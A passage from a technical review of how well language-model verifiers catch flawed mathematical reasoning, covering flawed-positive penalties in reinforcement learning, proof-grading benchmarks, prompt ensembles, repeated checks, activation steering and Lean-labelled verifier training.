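- how well the reasoning supports the answer, including whether the answer changes when someone alters a pivotal step
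- how often 16 new attempts give the same answer
- how similar the reasoning is across the attempts that agree.

With weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero, the score is

$$\text{RAFS} = 100\prod_{m=1}^{4} s_m^{\,w_m}.$$

In their example, an item is bought for \$40 and sold for \$55. The model computes $55-40=10$, adds an invented "\$5 adjustment" and gets the right profit of \$15. The steps should score badly, and because the four scores are multiplied, the other three can't fully make up for it. With equal weights, though, a step score of 0.1 and three scores of 0.9 still give 52 out of 100.

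The division by $x-3$ would be harder to catch. If the question asks for the smallest solution, repeated attempts will agree on 2, they may well all divide by $x-3$, and altering the division would change the answer. Three of the four numbers would therefore be high, and catching the flaw would depend on the verifier. RAFS still needs a model that can detect the flaw, even though it doesn't train a reward model.

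The method would also use an estimated 12 to 25 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, and it would often abstain because it needs two usable alterations of pivotal steps. If it tries three alterations and each has a 55% chance of being usable, it gets fewer than two in 42.5% of cases. Shukla and colleagues assumed the 55% figure for planning. They have specified a pilot on 100 problems and a main study with 2,400 annotated solutions, but no experimental results exist yet.

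*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) keeps the first 90% of a successful chain of reasoning and has the model write new endings. If these often go wrong, the original answer was probably a lucky guess. This happened more often with short solutions. The test can't detect a flaw that leads to the right answer every time.

### What the penalty costs

Penalising flawed positives may discard useful early progress. The penalty led to a slower start in Ding and colleagues' first trial, but the loss was temporary. They also varied the penalty for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 with $\lambda=2/3$, 36.8 with $\lambda=1$ and 39.6 with $\lambda=4/3$. (The paper prints 2/3 and 4/3 as 1/3 and −1/3, which are the values of $1-\lambda$.) The harshest penalty did best, so early help from flawed positives evidently mattered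 less than the default implies. That may not hold for a policy that finds hardly any sound solutions at first.

The other objection is that a detector also punishes sound solutions that it wrongly flags. In the second group of eight above, such a solution would get a negative advantage. Ding and colleagues' comparison of two detectors suggests that these false alarms matter. Training with FAPO's critic gave better results than training with the model it was trained from, although that model caught more flawed positives. The policy's reward doesn't depend on where the error is, so the better results probably came from fewer false alarms.

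Self-corrected solutions are the clearest example of sound work that could be marked as flawed, since the critic looks for the earliest error even if a later line corrects it. FAPO's solutions became shorter during training, which Ding and colleagues welcome as a sign of relying less on self-correction. This change may be more efficient, but it could also discourage a policy from checking its work when a problem requires it.

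Outside mathematics, *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports that a checker of physical relations fully rejected 4.9% of solutions with right answers and gave another 5.4% only partial credit. The paper treats the full rejections as the checker's mistakes and attributes disagreements to gaps in its coverage, though some of the rejected solutions could have reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. In medicine, *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) tries to protect unusual solutions by also crediting steps that depart from the reference reasoning but help to reach the right answer. That rule would also credit flawed steps, such as the division by $x-3$ when the question asks for the smallest solution.

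## Does a specialised verifier beat a general reasoning model?

Developers who need a checker can train one, as Ding and colleagues did, or ask a strong general model whether a solution is correct, perhaps many times. Using a general model requires no labelled data, and the checking improves whenever a better model comes out. On Hard2Verify, the best general models clearly beat the PRMs, but those PRMs came from an older generation of models, so the result doesn't settle which approach is better.

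### How far better prompts take a small model

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested only general models: two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 families, with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The models judged olympiad-level proofs from three datasets (IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench) without a reference solution or marking scheme. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them.

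In these tests, published in April 2026, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, the share of proofs that got the same verdict in three separate runs, with smaller models trailing the frontier models by up to about 25%. The smaller models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected sound proofs at almost the same rate. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because it began rejecting sound proofs.

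When gpt-oss-120B missed a flaw, it had often repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or had supplied the missing justification itself. Naik and colleagues used the coding assistant Claude Code to search for prompts that prevent this. The search used 140 flawed proofs and continued until nearly every proof had at least one prompt under which gpt-oss-120B named the right error. The resulting twelve prompts together caught all but three of the errors, while the best single prompt caught 108. One prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps by having it try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. Another lists warning signs, including division in modular arithmetic without checking that the divisor allows it, which is similar to the error of dividing by $x-3$.

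Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the ability they need. The evidence is good for gpt-oss but weaker for Qwen3.5-35B, which flagged only 90 of the 140 proofs with the same prompts. About 85% of its objections matched the known error, so it found the flaw in roughly 76 proofs.

The twelve prompts were too strict for general use, and some rejected more than a third of sound proofs. A second search produced a more balanced ensemble of twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of both frontier models, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

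Even with the ensemble, the small models miss more flaws than the frontier models. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The small models also used twelve calls per proof, while the frontier models used one. Naik and colleagues don't report results for the frontier models with the same ensemble.

### A verifier trained on advanced proofs

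*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, includes a trained verifier. Its verification test has 888 proofs written by language models for problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full and recorded the first fatal error, if there was one, and any minor errors before it. One proof was meant to establish that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as the fatal error and a wrong sign convention four steps earlier as a minor one.

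To find difficult cases, the team kept only proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model, judged inconsistently over repeated checks. This removes easy proofs, but it probably also removes proofs with flaws that the model misses every time. Repeated checking can't catch those flaws, so the benchmark may overstate how well it works.

The table shows single-pass scores in percent. For the last column, a meta-verifier compared each model's stated reasons with the experts' annotations.

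| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean, reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Some of these errors reflect different standards for what counts as a flaw. The scoring counts a proof with only a minor slip as flawed, which makes lenient models look worse. GPT-5.5-xhigh errs by being too strict. In nearly all of the sound proofs it rejected, it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap and only one contained a misapplied theorem. The drop in the last column understates how often the reasons were wrong, because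 a correct rejection for the wrong reason still earns half credit.

The team trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward, giving 1 for a full match with the experts, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a right verdict with poor reasons and 0 for a wrong verdict. A verifier that reaches the right verdict by inventing a flaw can therefore get 0.5, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 multiplies its rewards and would give it 0. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, so the team had models repair some and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had approved. The final pipeline runs the trained verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if it passes every time.

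The next table shows how each part contributed on 94 proofs kept out of training. Each version in rows four to six adds something to the one above it.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
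| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight unanimous passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |

Training accounts for 17.6 of the 20.6 points gained over the untrained model, and repetition for the other 3.0. The largest single improvement, 12.7 points, came from the repaired proofs, so class balance mattered a lot here too. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts added 2.6 points. The sample is small, at 94 proofs. If about half are flawed, the eight passes caught roughly four more flawed proofs and rejected one more sound one.

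The paper reports no eight-pass run for GPT-5.5-xhigh, whose scores are averages over four single responses. Eight passes under the same rule would not have closed the gap, because requiring unanimity can't raise the share of sound proofs it accepts above 63.2%. Even if it then caught every flaw, its harmonic mean would be 77.5, still below the 79.1 of a single pass by the trained verifier. A majority vote might have helped it more, because its main weakness on these proofs was rejecting sound ones.

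A more serious problem with the comparison is that only the team's own pipeline receives a reference solution, according to the paper's appendix. The verifier's training data may also include other proofs for the same problems as the held-out proofs.

A reference solution can make a large difference to how well models grade proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) had models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had planted errors in the solutions. The study measured agreement with the human grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

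Fine-tuned graders in the same study did much worse without such help. SFT on synthetic flawed proofs raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement from 0.36 to 0.47 when the model had the reference solution and marking scheme, and from −0.11 to 0.06 when it had neither. A 9-billion-parameter version improved from 0.02 to 0.35 with them and from 0.06 to 0.07 without. The models ran without a reasoning phase, which may have limited them, but SFT seems to have taught them to apply a marking scheme more than to find flaws on their own. Some of the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh may therefore come from the reference solution.

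### What repeated checks can and can't catch

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) studied the rule that a single reported error is enough to reject a proof. DeepSeekMath-V2 applied it with 64 checks per proof. The rule looks extremely powerful if the passes are independent. A flaw that one pass misses 40% of the time would get past eight passes with probability

$$0.4^8 \approx 0.07\%.$$

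The cost, as with the 64 checks, is that more sound proofs fail. If one pass wrongly rejects them 5% of the time, eight passes do so with probability

$$1-0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

As *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* points out, extra passes can only add objections, so their number sets how strict the checker is.

In practice some flaws are much harder to notice than others, and a model that overlooks one on the first pass will probably overlook it again. Let $m$ be the chance that a single pass misses a particular flaw. The share of flaws that $k$ passes all miss is the average of $m^k$ over all flaws, and

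$$\mathbb{E}[m^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[m])^k.$$

Suppose the model always misses 30% of flaws and misses each of the others one time in seven. A single pass then misses 40% on average, as before, but eight passes still miss 30%, over 400 times the share that eight independent passes would miss. If the model always misses the division by $x-3$, eight passes are no more likely to catch it than one.

Correlation also reduces the cost. If the same 5% of sound proofs fail every time, eight passes reject 5% of them rather than 34%.

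The ablation in *AdvancedMathBench* shows both effects. A single pass missed 23% of flawed proofs. If the passes had erred independently, eight of them would have missed almost no flawed proofs but accepted only 19% of sound ones. The eight-pass pipeline missed 15% of flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of sound ones. About two thirds of the misses in a single pass therefore came from proofs that all eight passes accepted.

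If a model misses a flaw more than half of the time, taking a majority vote over more checks makes it more likely to accept the flawed proof. Voting mainly removes occasional false alarms. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, took a majority over eight checks by FARE-20B, a verifier fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20B. On Hard2Verify, the share of sound solutions it accepted rose from 76.2% to 87.3%, but the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error stayed almost the same (28.5% and 28.3%). Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority over 16 gradings scored only 5.46% higher than a single one. Their sampling settings kept a model's answers very similar, so voting could correct little.

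The ensemble of Naik and colleagues lies between the two rules, accepting a proof if at least eight of twelve calls approve it. If the calls were independent and had the same error rates of 40% and 5%, the ensemble would accept 5.7% of flawed proofs and reject only about 0.02% of sound ones. Its main advantage is that different prompts lead to different mistakes. Running the best single prompt twelve times was less accurate and less consistent than the ensemble, even with the best threshold chosen afterwards. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt was hardly better than using the original prompt.

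Ospanov and colleagues also got better results from 16 rounds by varying the question. Their method has a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate the arguments, with more rounds for promising or uncertain grades. Agreement with human grades rose from 0.46 under the best majority vote to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution, so it would not work for new research.

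### Adjusting strictness from the inside

Zhou and colleagues changed how strict a verifier is without retraining it or repeating the check. They noticed that a verifier's analysis of a step often just justifies a verdict the verifier already leans towards. That leaning should therefore be visible in the verifier's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before it writes the analysis.

They sampled 16 checks for each of many flawed solutions and kept the solutions that the same model sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They then recorded the activations at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step. The average before correct rejections minus the average before mistaken acceptances gives a direction $d$, which points towards strictness. During later checks, they replace the activation $h$ at each blank line with

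$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h+\alpha d}{\|h+\alpha d\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the rescaling keeps the activation's original length. They built a second direction, towards leniency, from sound solutions in the same way.

At the best settings for Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict direction reduced the number of flawed solutions accepted as fully correct by 33.3%, and the lenient direction reduced the number of sound solutions rejected by 56.5%. Steering also changed the written analysis. In one case, the model had accepted a solution that simplified $(x-16+100)-25$ to $x+44$. After steering, it computed the correct result, $x+59$, and identified the error, so it evidently could do the arithmetic but had not used that ability before.

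Steering every check in the same direction involves a trade-off, much like moving a PRM's threshold. Zhou and colleagues' method, VerifySteer, therefore adds a small trained classifier that estimates from the activations whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer steers towards strictness if the solution is probably wrong and towards leniency if it is probably correct, and leaves alone any activation that already points the right way. The method needs about 11,000 labelled solutions but no fine-tuning of the verifier.

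In these May 2026 results on Hard2Verify, VerifySteer raised the share of flawed solutions in which FARE-20B found the first error from 28.5% to 37.3%, about 14 more out of 158. The share of sound solutions it accepted also rose, from 76.2% to 81.0%, only two more out of 42. The harmonic mean of the two shares rose from 41.5 to 51.1. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the mean rose from 29.1 to 33.4. A majority vote over eight checks scored 31.2 and needed seven times as much computing. Steering corrects some leniency, but most errors on hard proofs remain. Even the steered FARE-20B scored well below the 60.6 and 69.7 that Pandit and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 in October 2025.

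### Do specialised verifiers go out of date?

Zhou and colleagues argue against specialised training because models get better at verifying as they get better at solving problems, so new general models soon overtake verifiers built on old ones. With steering, the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 29.7 on ProcessBench, slightly above a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's poorly labelled data. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the same older generation as that PRM, scored 70.5 to 73.5, about level with a steered Qwen3-8B at 72.3. Good training data can evidently keep a verifier competitive for a while.

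Problem-solving ability is also an imperfect predictor of verification ability. Across eleven models in *AdvancedMathBench*, those that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof-writing ability and the harmonic mean, which also reflects acceptance of sound proofs, was only 0.21. It was lower because some of the strongest provers rejected many sound proofs.

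To test this, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, first used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to solve problems. This raised its accuracy on final answers from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it a better verifier. Then they trained the same model as a verifier on 10,634 proofs with labels from Lean. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote each proof in ordinary prose, which is all the verifier reads, and paired every step with a formal version, without seeing Lean's feedback. Lean checked the formal steps up to the first failure, and a second model filtered out failures caused only by syntax.

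The October 2026 results include two models released since July, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The first two columns show balanced accuracy for whole proofs, the third shows the usual ProcessBench score, and the last shows the share of proofs in the team's own benchmark for which the model labelled every step correctly.

| Verifier | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
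|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Specialised training helps a great deal when comparing models of the same size, although some of the gain on Hard2Verify may come from better formatting. The untrained model scored below 50% on that benchmark, which is worse than random guessing, and the scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong. The general models still score 8 to 13 points higher than the Lean-trained verifier on Hard2Verify and 15 to 19 points higher on IMO-GradingBench. They are presumably far larger, so the comparison doesn't show how the same training would affect a model of their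 size.

The small verifier comes closest on LeanPRM-Bench, but the labels there are less reliable. In an audit of the data before its final filtering, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of 47 proofs that the Lean procedure had labelled as flawed. The filtering removed the worst categories, but in the two largest that remained, Claude Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The trained verifier may have learned some of these labelling mistakes.

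Claude Sonnet 5 and the three commercial models in the table all disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of its 200 proofs. Many of those labels may be wrong. If the labels are right, the models share weaknesses, and a second opinion from another company's model would not have caught these errors.
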